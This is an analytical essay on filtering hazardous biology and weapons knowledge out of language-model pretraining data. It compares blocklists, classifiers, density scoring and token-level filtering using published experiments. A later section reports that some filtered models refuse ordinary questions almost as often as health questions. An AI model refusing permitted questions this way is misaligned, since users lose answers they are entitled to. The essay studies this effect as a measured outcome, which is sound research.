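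A flag also doesn't mean that the abstract contains production content. The model had instructions to count contextual evidence, such as an experimental design that implies a concern the authors never state, and clear contextual evidence was enough for a score of 3. This makes sense for choosing papers for expert review, but a language model trains on the words in the document. A filter that used these flags as labels would remove some papers because of what their experiments imply, along with any vaccine or test they report.

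### Labelling examples that experts cannot share

Expert labellers also may not be allowed to show anyone a true example of the most dangerous material. Anthropic ran into this problem when it worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The NNSA had to protect classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

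NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. The agency then wrote a list of risk indicators at a classification level that it could share, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of concerning and benign synthetic prompts. NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the expected labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

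The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and was right on 96.2% overall. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were concerning, so relatively few were available to test for false positives. In real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were only discussing the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. A second system that summarised several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. Anthropic still judged that the classifier worked well in practice, and noted that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that synthetic data has difficulty capturing.

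This classifier classifies conversations, and nobody has shown that the method works as well for training documents. Mixed documents would probably be harder to classify, because a set of clearly harmful and clearly benign examples contains none of them. Developers could build synthetic mixed documents by inserting invented production passages, which experts judge to be realistic but unusable, into real treatment or detection text, which usually isn't secret. They would need to check that the classifier recognises the content of the inserted passages and not just a change in writing style.

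Secret examples can still be useful for testing. Experts on the WMDP project identified 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues kept them as a private test. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is reasonable evidence that harmless examples can substitute for sensitive ones, although the questions were short and came from a single project. A developer could ask an agency to run a similar test on a filter, using documents the developer never sees.

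### A labelling rule for mixed documents

A workable rule could be quite short:

1. Label sentences or passages, even if the filter will remove whole documents.
2. Use "production" for text that gives the reader a step, a setting or a piece of code that would help make, enhance or deploy the hazard. Naming the hazard, or saying that somebody made it, is not enough.
3. Use "shared" when the same statement also has a defensive use, and "defensive" when it has only that use.
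4. Include purely defensive documents about the same hazard among the harmless examples.
5. Decide what to remove after counting how much text has each label.

Some cases remain difficult:

| Text | Suggested label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A review cites a production paper but doesn't describe the method | Background | The filter can judge the cited paper separately |
| A detection section explains how the laboratory made its test sample | Production for those sentences, defensive for the rest | The heading doesn't change what the sentences teach |
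| A paper reports that a production method failed | Production | It saves an attacker the attempt |
| A textbook teaches a general laboratory technique | Background, unless it solves a problem specific to the hazard | Otherwise the label would cover much of basic biology |
| A test confirms that a sample is agent X | Shared | A hospital can identify the hazard, and an attacker can check the product |
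| A plan describes how responders would contain agent X | Defensive, or shared if it would help an attacker get round the response | Li and colleagues include likely responses among the hazardous knowledge in their chemistry questions |

Labellers also need a way to mark whole documents whose passages are dangerous only in combination, and an "uncertain" label for passages on which experts disagree. O'Brien and colleagues told their model to count borderline text as hazardous, which is defensible when missing a hazard is the greater worry. In mixed documents, though, much of the borderline text is likely to be about treatment or detection, so a developer who follows the same policy would probably lose much of it.

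## Filtering whole documents

Once a developer has labelled examples, the simplest filter to build keeps or removes whole documents. Whether it keeps the agent X review depends partly on the review's production content, but also on its vocabulary, its length and the chosen threshold.

### The pipeline step by step

O'Brien and colleagues describe a filter with two stages. The first is a word search that needs little compute. The second is a classifier that needs more and takes context into account.

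1. A program searches the document for the 6,178 technical terms on the blocklist.
2. A document with fewer than two of the terms goes straight into the training data.
3. A document with two or more goes to the classifier, which the researchers call escalation.
4. The classifier reads the document in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens and gives each chunk a score between 0 and 1.
5. If any chunk scores above the threshold, the filter removes the whole document.

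Step 5 is the any-chunk rule. Step 3 is slightly uncertain because one sentence in the paper implies that escalation requires more than two terms, while the threshold is two or more in the other descriptions.

The classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that scores text instead of generating it. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 documents, about a third of them labelled hazardous. They also tried two older models of the same family, which did worse, probably because ModernBERT can process more text at once.

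Building the pipeline and running it on all the training data took about 0.83% as much computation as training the language model. Running the classifier on the escalated pretraining documents accounted for only about 0.22%. At the same computation per document, running it on the entire pretraining corpus would have taken about 2.6%. The blocklist therefore saves some computation, but a developer working at this scale could probably do without it. The classifier would then also check any hazardous documents that contain fewer than two listed terms, which the blocklist never escalates.

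The agent X review would almost certainly go to the classifier, since a long technical article on a hazard contains many listed terms. The review fills three chunks, of 8,192, 8,192 and 3,616 tokens. In the layout given earlier, the production section runs from about token 7,000 to token 8,500, so most of it is in the first chunk. The detection and treatment sections are entirely in the second. If the first chunk scores above the threshold, the filter removes all 20,000 tokens, regardless of the second chunk's score.

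### How accurate the blocklist is

Blocklists have long been used to clean web text, but they match words regardless of why an author used them. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues of an early web collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, among works on the cultural biases of content moderation.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist on two sets of documents. The smaller set came mainly from scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The mixed set also included web documents that a language model had labelled.

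| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly papers and rewrites | 58% | 98% |
| The same, plus web documents | 44% | 98% |

The blocklist appears to have excellent recall but poor precision. About 36% of the mixed set is hazardous, so flagging every document would give a precision of about 36%, not much worse than the blocklist's 44%.

However, the added web documents were ones that the blocklist had already escalated. The published percentages support this, since they imply that the blocklist flagged essentially all 7,664 added documents, of which 1,027 were labeled hazardous and 6,637 harmless. The fall in precision from 58% to 44% therefore comes from harmless pages that were in the test only because the blocklist had flagged them. The problem with the recall figure is more serious, because none of the added pages had got past the blocklist, so the test could not measure how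 many hazardous web pages it misses.

The smaller set is more informative about the removal of harmless documents. The blocklist flagged about 53% of the harmless documents in this set, by the same arithmetic. These are largely general biology papers and rewrites of them, so escalation is only weak evidence that a biology paper is hazardous. This false-positive rate is acceptable if a classifier checks the escalated documents, but O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on data filtered with the blocklist alone.

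The blocklist is also more likely to filter out long documents than short ones, because it counts terms and ignores length. If listed terms appeared at random in ordinary biology text, about once every 10,000 tokens, a 1,200-token web page would have less than a 1% chance of containing at least two. A 20,000-token review would have a chance of about 59%, and a 160,000-token book would almost always contain at least two. Real terms cluster by subject, so the actual chances would differ, but a rule based on terms per thousand tokens would avoid this bias.

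O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of either stage on the real training corpora because that would have required labelling a very large number of documents. They think their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

### What the threshold changes

The models in these experiments were trained in two phases. The main pretraining phase used 409.9 million web documents. A shorter second phase, called annealing, used about 89 million documents, with half of the text from the web and half from scientific, encyclopaedic and instructional sources. A developer can filter the two phases differently.

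On the pretraining data, the blocklist alone removed 8.42% of documents, or about 34.5 million. With the classifier added at a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 0.94%, or about 3.9 million. Adding the classifier kept about 30.7 million documents that the blocklist alone would have removed, roughly eight in nine.

The annealing data allows a comparison of three settings:

| Filter | Share of documents removed | Documents removed | Share of escalated documents removed |
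|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 9.36% | 8.3 million | 100% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | 4.96% | 4.4 million | 53% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 2.02% | 1.8 million | 22% |

The two lower rows use the same classifier and blocklist. Raising the threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 kept another 2.6 million documents in the training data.

A threshold of 0.0105 is very low. The classifier's score estimates the probability that text is hazardous, so the filter removes a document if any one of its chunks scores just above 1%. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. The production section of a mixed document like the review may therefore make little difference to whether the filter removes it. A chunk about treating agent X, with no production content, could easily score above 1%, especially since the classifier's training examples included whole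 papers on dangerous viruses labelled as hazardous.

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags a chunk only if it scores the chunk as more likely hazardous than not. This threshold would probably keep many purely defensive documents. It would be less likely to keep the agent X review, whose first chunk contains production content, and it would let through some hazardous documents that the lower threshold catches.

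### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of filters and tested all of them on the WMDP biology questions, where a lower score is better. Many of these questions could be guessed from the four possible answers alone. Three other language models got between 50% and 55% right without seeing the question, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. Before testing, the researchers therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, leaving 868.

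The researchers also used a second format, called cloze, with 1,076 questions. They measure the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers separately, without showing it the answers side by side, and count the most likely one as its choice. Guessing would score 25% in either format. MMLU is a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, cloze | MMLU |
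|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% |

All four combinations worked. On the cloze questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice they still beat guessing, but their lead was 35% to 50% smaller than the unfiltered model's. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points.

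O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filter had removed practice at answering multiple-choice questions along with the biology. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples screened with the blocklist. Both models improved by about two points on WMDP, and the filtered one remained about ten points behind. Its lower scores therefore seem to reflect missing knowledge.

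The differences among the four filtered models are too small to rank them with confidence. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model's score on the same 868 questions appears as both 43.20% and 43.55%, so differences of half a point may not be meaningful. O'Brien and colleagues conclude only that the best combination depends on how a developer weighs hazardous knowledge against general knowledge.

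Still, the table contains an encouraging result on collateral removal. Among the models whose pretraining data was filtered with the blocklist alone, adding the classifier during annealing cut removals from 8.3 million documents to 4.4 million and barely changed the WMDP scores, which fell by 1.4 points on multiple choice and rose by 2.3 on cloze. The documents that the classifier cleared seem to have contained little of the knowledge that WMDP tests, so removing them brought little or no safety benefit.

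The threshold of 0.5 would be attractive if it worked as well, since that filter removed far fewer documents. The paper's table of results omits it, but O'Brien and colleagues released the model trained with it. *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page that documents the released models, lists this one as having an "extra weak" filter in both phases. The models' documentation also includes its benchmark scores. A developer should compare those scores with the ones above before choosing 0.5, because the 0.94% figure measures only how much the filter removes.

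### Why long documents are at greater risk

The any-chunk rule gives a long document more chances to be removed by mistake. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and that each mistake is independent of the others. A document survives only if the classifier clears every chunk, so for a harmless document with *n* chunks:

> chance of removal = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

The table applies this to documents of the kinds discussed earlier, assuming for the sake of the calculation that all of them are harmless.

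| Document | Tokens | Chunks | Chance of wrongful removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat report | 1,800 | 1 | 1% |
| Patent | 11,000 | 2 | 2% |
| Review article | 20,000 | 3 | 3% |
| Average book in the Pile's largest book collection | 160,000 | 20 | 18% |
| Long textbook | 400,000 | 49 | 39% |

A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks would remove more than a third of the long textbooks. To keep that loss to 1%, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless chunk in 4,900. One wrong flag also removes 400,000 tokens when the document is a textbook, compared with 1,800 when it is a threat report.

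Smaller chunks would make wrongful removal more likely if the error rate per chunk stayed the same. With 512-token chunks, the review would have 40 chunks and a 33% chance of being wrongly removed.

The chunks of one book share an author, a subject and a vocabulary, so they are not independent. If the classifier wrongly flags one chapter of a virology textbook, it will probably flag others too. In the extreme case, where the classifier makes the same decision about every chunk of a book, a 49-chunk textbook has the same 1% chance of removal as a one-page document. The true removal rate across all textbooks probably lies between 1% and 39%.

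This is less reassuring than it sounds. Take 1,000 harmless textbooks of 49 chunks each, and suppose that 100 of them cover infectious disease while the other 900 cover unrelated subjects. Let the classifier wrongly flag 10% of the chunks in the disease textbooks and none in the others. The average error rate is still 1%, but the results are quite different:

| | Textbooks removed | Disease textbooks removed |
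|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly over all chunks | 389 of 1,000 | 39 of 100 |
| Errors only in disease textbooks | 99 of 1,000 | 99 of 100 |

The total loss is much smaller when the errors are concentrated, but the filter then removes nearly every textbook on infectious disease. A developer who looked only at the share of textbooks removed would think the second classifier was better.

This effect would have been small in O'Brien and colleagues' corpora. Their pretraining documents average about 1,200 tokens, well within a single chunk. The scientific papers in their annealing data average only about 370 tokens, which suggests that many are abstracts. Although they say that many documents were too long for the classifier to read at once, most must have fitted into one chunk. The same filter would therefore probably remove a larger share of the text from a corpus of full-length textbooks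 and patents than it did in their experiments.

The any-chunk rule is useful because it prevents hundreds of harmless pages from hiding production content that appears in only one part of a long document. It also gives the classifier more than one chance to catch a document with several hazardous chunks. If the classifier catches 80% of hazardous chunks, the rule catches a document containing two of them 96% of the time, again assuming independent errors.

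A developer could require two flagged chunks instead of one before removing a document. If each harmless chunk has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, this would cut the wrongful removal of 49-chunk textbooks from 39% to about 9%. But it would keep any mixed document whose production content is all in one chunk, which may be true of the agent X review.

### Scoring by density

Another approach is to measure how much of a document is hazardous and remove it only if the share is high enough. A density score is:

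> density = hazardous tokens ÷ all tokens

The agent X review has 600 production tokens out of 20,000, a density of 3%, so a filter with a 5% cut-off keeps it. But if all 600 tokens are in the first chunk, the density of that chunk is 600 ÷ 8,192, or 7.3%. The same cut-off applied to chunks would flag the chunk, and the any-chunk rule would then remove the whole review.

A density filter may therefore keep or remove the review depending on where it measures the density and where the chunks begin. If a boundary splits the production content into two halves of 300 tokens, each chunk has a density of 3.7%, and the filter flags neither. A developer can reduce this problem by overlapping the chunks, so that most passages appear whole in at least one.

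Density over whole documents has the opposite length bias from the any-chunk rule:

| Document containing 600 production tokens | Density |
|---|---|
| Threat report of 1,800 tokens | 33% |
| Review of 20,000 tokens | 3% |
| Textbook of 400,000 tokens | 0.15% |

All three documents contain the same amount of production content, and a reader could learn about as much from each. A 5% cut-off would remove only the threat report. Keeping the textbook may be sensible, since removing it would also discard 399,400 other tokens, but the cut-off lets production content through whenever enough other text surrounds it.

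The developer also has to decide what counts as a hazardous token. The density of production content is the right measure for mixed documents, but measuring it requires recognising production content sentence by sentence. Counting the names of hazards is much easier, but a hospital guideline on agent X may name it in every paragraph, and so have a higher density of names than a laboratory manual that names it once and then explains how to make it.

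### Anthropic's comparison of methods

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested a real density score of this kind, along with several other ways of scoring documents. They were looking for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, often shortened to CBRN. By their count they tried six methods, which fall into five types:

| Method | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
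| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled examples, judges the text | Moderate |
| Prompted classifier | A large language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judges the text against written rules | High |
| Holdout loss | Compares how well two models predict the text, one of which has studied harmful documents | High |
| FastText | A simple classifier looks at words and pairs of words | Low |
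| Named entities | A program measures the density of hazardous names | Lowest |

Holdout loss compares how well two language models predict a document, one trained on a lot of weapons text and one ordinary. If the first model predicts it much better, the document is probably about weapons. The comparison covers the whole document, so the method would probably behave like a density score on a mixed one. A big improvement on 600 tokens would have little effect on an average over 20,000.

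To compare the methods, Chen and colleagues needed labelled documents and had none. They generated some by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and asking a version of it without the usual refusals to answer questions from WMDP. They then calculated an F1 score for every method except named entities, which they had designed to find only certain kinds of harm. F1 combines precision and recall:

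> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A filter with 75% precision and 60% recall, as in the earlier invented example, has an F1 of 0.67. The prompted classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94.

We can learn very little from these scores about how a classifier handles mixed documents. Each test document answered either a harmless question or a harmful one, so none resembled a review with a production section between pages of treatment and background. A classifier could score 0.96 on this test and still handle documents like the agent X review inconsistently.

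Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole training corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the small fine-tuned classifier for that. They also tried combining it with other methods. One combination flagged documents with named entities in parallel. Another was a two-step filter that joined the fine-tuned classifier to the prompted one, presumably so that the better judge could check the work of the cheaper one. They trained models from scratch on the filtered data, with these results:

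- **Fine-tuned classifier alone.** At the chosen threshold, WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%.
- **Fine-tuned classifier and named entities.** This was no more consistently successful than the fine-tuned classifier alone.
- **Two-step filter.** WMDP performance did not fall at all, and even rose slightly.

The two-step filter's failure is surprising because it combined the two methods that scored highest on the synthetic documents. Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also think harm may be too subtle to specify well in written instructions, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples.

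O'Brien and colleagues also used two steps, but their filter worked. Their second step was a classifier trained on labelled examples, including tens of thousands of real web documents that the first step had escalated. This may explain the difference, although the two projects also used different models, data and targets. Either way, developers should test a filter on real documents, including mixed ones, before relying on it.

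The successful filter had a fairly modest effect. Guessing would score 25%, and filtering reduced the model's margin above that from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues report. They found no significant loss on their tests of harmless abilities at that filtering threshold.

They also read samples of what the classifier had flagged and found that the samples matched what they wanted to remove. They do not report how many documents the filter removed or how it scored documents too long to process in one pass, so a reader cannot tell whether it discarded many reviews and textbooks. Reading flagged samples would not necessarily reveal this, because a mixed document contains harmful information and so looks like a correct removal.

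### What developers report

Developers of commercial models say much less about their filters. The model card for *gpt-oss*, the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, adds one detail to the statement described earlier: the filters reused from GPT-4o were CBRN filters.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on the safety of the same models, repeats this and adds that OpenAI downsampled several biology datasets by a factor of about two. Downsampling means training on less of a dataset, regardless of what each document contains. If a dataset held 100 reviews like the one on agent X and OpenAI dropped half at random, the model would miss 30,000 tokens of production content and 300,000 tokens of defensive content, the same ten-to-one ratio as when a single review is removed. Downsampling would remove papers with no production content at the same rate. OpenAI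 may have had good reasons for choosing those datasets, but the paper describes the training data only briefly and does not give them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, also released in August 2025, is more general. Its passage on training data mentions filters for personal information and classifiers that help to keep out harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual content involving minors. Weapons text could count as harmful, but the passage doesn't mention it. The 2026 technical report on the Beam model, discussed earlier, describes no filter aimed at weapons.

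None of these statements mentions a filter for text about cyberattacks. Some developers may still have one, since companies may filter more than they announce, and they may have said more about other models. But the statements give little evidence of whether or how developers filter threat reports, the fourth genre of mixed document.

The research filters don't show how many threat reports a cyber filter would discard. Chen and colleagues targeted CBRN weapons. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove only hazardous biology, so they gave their classifier the WMDP project's collection of offensive cybersecurity text as examples of harmless documents. The classifier learned to keep text about hacking, so the share of documents it removed can't be used to estimate what a cyber filter would remove.

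## Filtering passages and single tokens

Dropping the whole agent X review removes 600 tokens of production content and 19,400 harmless tokens, or about 32 harmless tokens for every token of production content. A filter that cuts within the document can discard far fewer harmless tokens, but it has to locate the production content, not just detect it.

### Cutting the review into passages

Suppose a filter divides the review into 40 passages of 500 tokens. In the layout given earlier, the production section fills exactly three of them, so dropping them removes all 600 production tokens, along with 900 harmless ones. The detection and treatment sections stay intact.

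The cuts line up with the section's boundaries only by luck. If they fell 250 tokens later, the section would touch four passages, and removing all four would also delete 1,400 harmless tokens, including the start of the detection section. Cutting at headings or paragraph breaks avoids this if the corpus has preserved them.

Removing longer passages discards more useful text. O'Brien and colleagues score text in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens, so a developer could use their classifier to remove only the flagged chunk instead of applying the any-chunk rule. For the agent X review, removing only the first chunk would keep the detection and treatment sections. It would also discard everything about the properties of agent X and leave the last 308 tokens of the production section in the second chunk.

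Very short passages have the opposite problem, because they give the classifier too little context. An instruction to repeat the previous step twice could come from a weapons manual or a cookbook. One solution is to include the surrounding pages in the classifier's input but score only the passage in the middle.

### Cutting single tokens

Now suppose the filter classifies each token separately, catching 90% of production tokens and wrongly flagging 2% of harmless ones. It removes 540 production tokens and 388 harmless ones, leaving 60 production tokens.

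The passage filter above made no mistakes, so comparing it with this token filter isn't quite fair. The table adds a passage filter with the token filter's error rates, with results averaged over many documents like the review.

| Filter | Production tokens removed | Production tokens left | Harmless tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 600 | 0 | 19,400 |
| Passages, no errors | 600 | 0 | 900 |
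| Passages, 90% recall and 2% wrongly flagged | 540 | 60 | 1,180 |
| Tokens, 90% recall and 2% wrongly flagged | 540 | 60 | 388 |

At equal error rates, the token filter removes about a third as much harmless text as the passage filter. But this advantage depends heavily on the token filter wrongly flagging only 2% of harmless tokens. If that rate rose above 4.6%, it would remove more harmless text than a passage filter that made no errors.

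A passage filter leaves a few large gaps, while a token filter's 388 wrongly flagged tokens could be scattered through the whole review, at about one token in 50. If the errors were spread evenly, 120 of them would be in the defensive content, and they could include the name of a drug or the "not" in a warning.

A 2% error rate would be far too high over a whole corpus. Suppose production content makes up one token in 100,000 of a corpus of 500 billion tokens. The filter would catch 4.5 million production tokens and wrongly remove about 10 billion harmless ones, or more than 2,000 for every production token it caught. A developer could avoid most of these errors by running a passage filter first and using the token filter only inside the flagged passages. In the review, the token filter would then process only 900 harmless tokens and wrongly remove about 18.

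### How Rathi and Radford label tokens

Rathi and Radford tested token filtering on medicine because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities even without filtering. They wanted the models to forget medicine and used biology as the nearest subject to retain. They trained the models on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages.

Labels for individual tokens, unlike document labels, are not easy to find or generate. Rathi and Radford got theirs from a sparse autoencoder. For each token it reads, a language model internally produces a long list of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites that list as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as references to health or research on one particular drug.

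They labelled tokens in three steps:

1. **Find the medical features.** They took a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 9B model. One language model described each feature in words, and another judged which descriptions were medical. After they discarded descriptions that fitted poorly, 600 features remained.
2. **Label the clearest tokens.** A token counts as medical if at least two of the 600 features respond to it very strongly, at four or more standard deviations above their average. Requiring two features helps to exclude tokens from neighbouring subjects such as biochemistry.
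3. **Spread the label to neighbours.** A token next to a medical one also becomes medical if any of the 600 features responds to it at all. This step repeats until no more tokens change.

The third step is needed because labeling single words can miss the rest of a phrase. In "insert the catheter", the second step might label only "catheter", but a filter should cover all three words.

Running a model of that size over the whole training corpus would have taken too much compute. Rathi and Radford therefore labelled a sample of 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers. They used 8.2 million tokens from that sample to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run.

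The classifier uses the text on both sides of a word, because whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security may depend on a word that comes later. An ordinary language model uses only the preceding text, so Rathi and Radford trained one small model to process text left to right and another to process it right to left, then fitted a linear classifier to the two models' combined activations.

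The final version scored an F1 of 0.894 on test documents from FineWeb-Edu. ModernBERT-Large, the kind of model O'Brien and colleagues used to filter documents, scored 0.812 on the same task. Part of the improvement came from training on text close to the target, half of it from PubMed.

An F1 of 0.894 is good, but the classifier disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens. If it wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless tokens in the agent X review, it would remove 2,134 of them, more than twice as many as the error-free passage filter would. This comparison is rough, because the 11% includes missed medical tokens and some labels were themselves wrong, but it suggests that the 2% in the table is optimistic.

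Rathi and Radford's document classifier had a higher F1 (0.941) than their token classifier but made a worse filter. It flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in them were medical according to the sparse autoencoder. Most documents in the corpus mixed medical and other text. Only about 23% had no medical tokens, and 37% were more than 10% medical. The remaining 40% had a little medical text, which a document filter would usually let through.

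### Loss masking and token removal

The filter can treat a flagged token in two ways. Both act on the loss, which measures the model's error in predicting a token. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss.

Under **loss masking**, the model receives the flagged token as input, but the training procedure ignores the loss on that token, so the model isn't trained to predict it. Under **token removal**, the filter also replaces the flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it as input.

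Take the invented sentence from earlier:

> After making agent X by doing A and then B, the team gave drug Y to the exposed mice, and all of them recovered.

If the filter flags "by doing A and then B", loss masking keeps those words in the model's context when it predicts "drug Y". The sentence stays coherent, but the model may form some internal representation of A and B because they help it predict what follows. Token removal replaces the words with placeholders, so the model can't learn anything from them, though the rest of the sentence may be harder to interpret.

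Loss masking also does less harm when the filter makes a mistake. If the filter wrongly flags "drug Y", a model trained with loss masking still receives the name as input and can use it to predict that the mice recovered, whereas a model trained with token removal would learn only that something cured them. A developer who worries mainly about losing treatment knowledge might therefore prefer loss masking, even though it suppresses the unwanted subject less strongly.

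### What token filtering did to the models

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At 521 million parameters, they compared token and document filtering at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Across this range, token filtering did less damage than document filtering to the model's predictions of biology text, for the same damage to its predictions of medical text.

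The gap grew with model size. With token removal, the 1.8-billion-parameter model needed over 7,000 times as much compute as an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. With document filtering, it needed about 30 times as much.

Compute grows roughly with the square of model size under this training recipe, so a factor of 7,000 implies that the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than the smallest model in the series, so the factor was probably extrapolated from a trend line. It also doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times the effort to restore the knowledge. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers, recovery took about twice as much text after loss masking as after document filtering, and nearly nine times as much after token removal.

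On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects did not noticeably change. After token filtering, correct answers to open-ended health questions became 10 or 20 times rarer (the paper gives both figures).

One of those questions was how adults usually get botulism, an illness caused by a bacterial toxin. The unfiltered model correctly mentioned contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but made several errors. The loss-masked model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the model trained with token removal described a process of cell division. These are single answers from small models, but they show that the filter succeeded by removing basic knowledge about an illness and its cause.

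*DETER* includes an independent comparison of the two filters, using token removal on models of up to about 1 billion parameters. It measures task loss, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer to a question. The table shows how much higher task loss was than in an unfiltered model.

| Model size | Document filter: medicine | Document filter: biology | Token filter: medicine | Token filter: biology |
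|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

Token filtering hurt both medicine and biology about twice as much as document filtering did. At the largest model size, the loss on medicine rose about three times as much as the loss on biology under either filter. These results don't refute Rathi and Radford, who compared the filters at equal damage to medicine, whereas *DETER* ran each filter at one setting per model size. A document filter strong enough to match the token filter on medicine might have hurt biology even more. But the results show that token filtering can substantially damage neighbouring knowledge in practice.

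The advantage under fine-tuning was also smaller in *DETER*. At the largest size, recovery took about 2.2 times as much text after token removal as after document filtering.

### Refusal after filtering

A model that lacks some knowledge may still need to recognise questions about it, so it can decline instead of making up an answer. Rathi and Radford trained their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

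- **Token removal.** The model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused no more of the ordinary ones.
- **Loss masking.** The model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model, and also left ordinary questions alone.
- **Document filtering.** The model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford think that a model trained with token filtering learns to refuse questions that contain unfamiliar words. This works well if the developer wants it to refuse the whole subject, but is much less useful for agent X, where the model should answer questions about treatment and refuse questions about synthesis. In a further test, models trained on filtered text could still distinguish medical text from other text, but they were worse than a model trained on unfiltered text at distinguishing neurology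 from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine control within the removed subject.

*Mark, Don't Erase* offers some support for this. Its models had learned hazardous biology and were then trained to refuse questions about it. In a randomised experiment, the models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. If this holds more generally, removing too much about a hazard could make a model worse at distinguishing which questions about it are safe to answer.

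### Imperfect labels and aggressive thresholds

When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, a small increase in the error rate made a good filter much less effective but had a smaller effect on a filter that was already poor.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold. The filter then removes nearly all of the unwanted text and much of the harmless text, so the model must learn the harmless subjects from what remains. With this approach, in models of up to 521 million parameters, the balance between forgetting medicine and retaining other subjects improved as the models grew. But more aggressive filtering made the models worse on all subjects.

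This approach relies on the harmless knowledge appearing in many places. General biology does, but the treatment for a rare toxin may appear in only a few dozen documents, most of which also discuss the toxin's properties or production. If an aggressive filter removes 80% of the text on treatment, a larger model can't recover facts that were only in that 80%.

Coarse labels worked surprisingly well. Rathi and Radford had a language model label whole sentences or documents instead of single tokens, then gave every token the label of the text it came from. A classifier trained on these labels was only slightly worse at finding medical tokens, although the difference grew somewhat as the models trained on the filtered text got larger. The method presumably worked because ordinary words appear in both medical and non-medical documents, so the classifier learns that they are weak evidence that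 a text is medical.

The same method could easily fail for agent X. If most documents about treating it also have a production section, document labels would teach the classifier to flag treatment terms, which is the same problem as with the WMDP papers. Sentence labels would be safer, since most sentences in a mixed document are clearly about either treatment or production.

Good labels are hard to get, which is one argument for gradient routing. This method keeps flagged text in the training data and directs what the model learns from it into a separable part of the model.

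### Separating topics and separating functions

Rathi and Radford's experiment separated two topics, medicine and biology. A developer filtering the agent X review needs to separate production content from defence content within one topic, and the experiment doesn't show that a token filter can do this.

Their filter removed mostly defensive knowledge. They based the forget set on medical exam topics. It included symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, medical devices, immunology and virology, but not public health or epidemiology. A filter that follows this definition would remove the treatment section of the agent X review and might keep parts of the production section that read like ordinary chemistry. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can suppress a topic, but a biosecurity filter should try to preserve this one.

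Text is harder to separate by function than by topic because a synthesis procedure and a treatment study for agent X share many terms, while medicine and biology differ in much of their vocabulary. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that harmless and hazardous requests also look similar in a language model's early layers and separate mainly in the deeper ones. A small classifier may therefore struggle to tell them apart.

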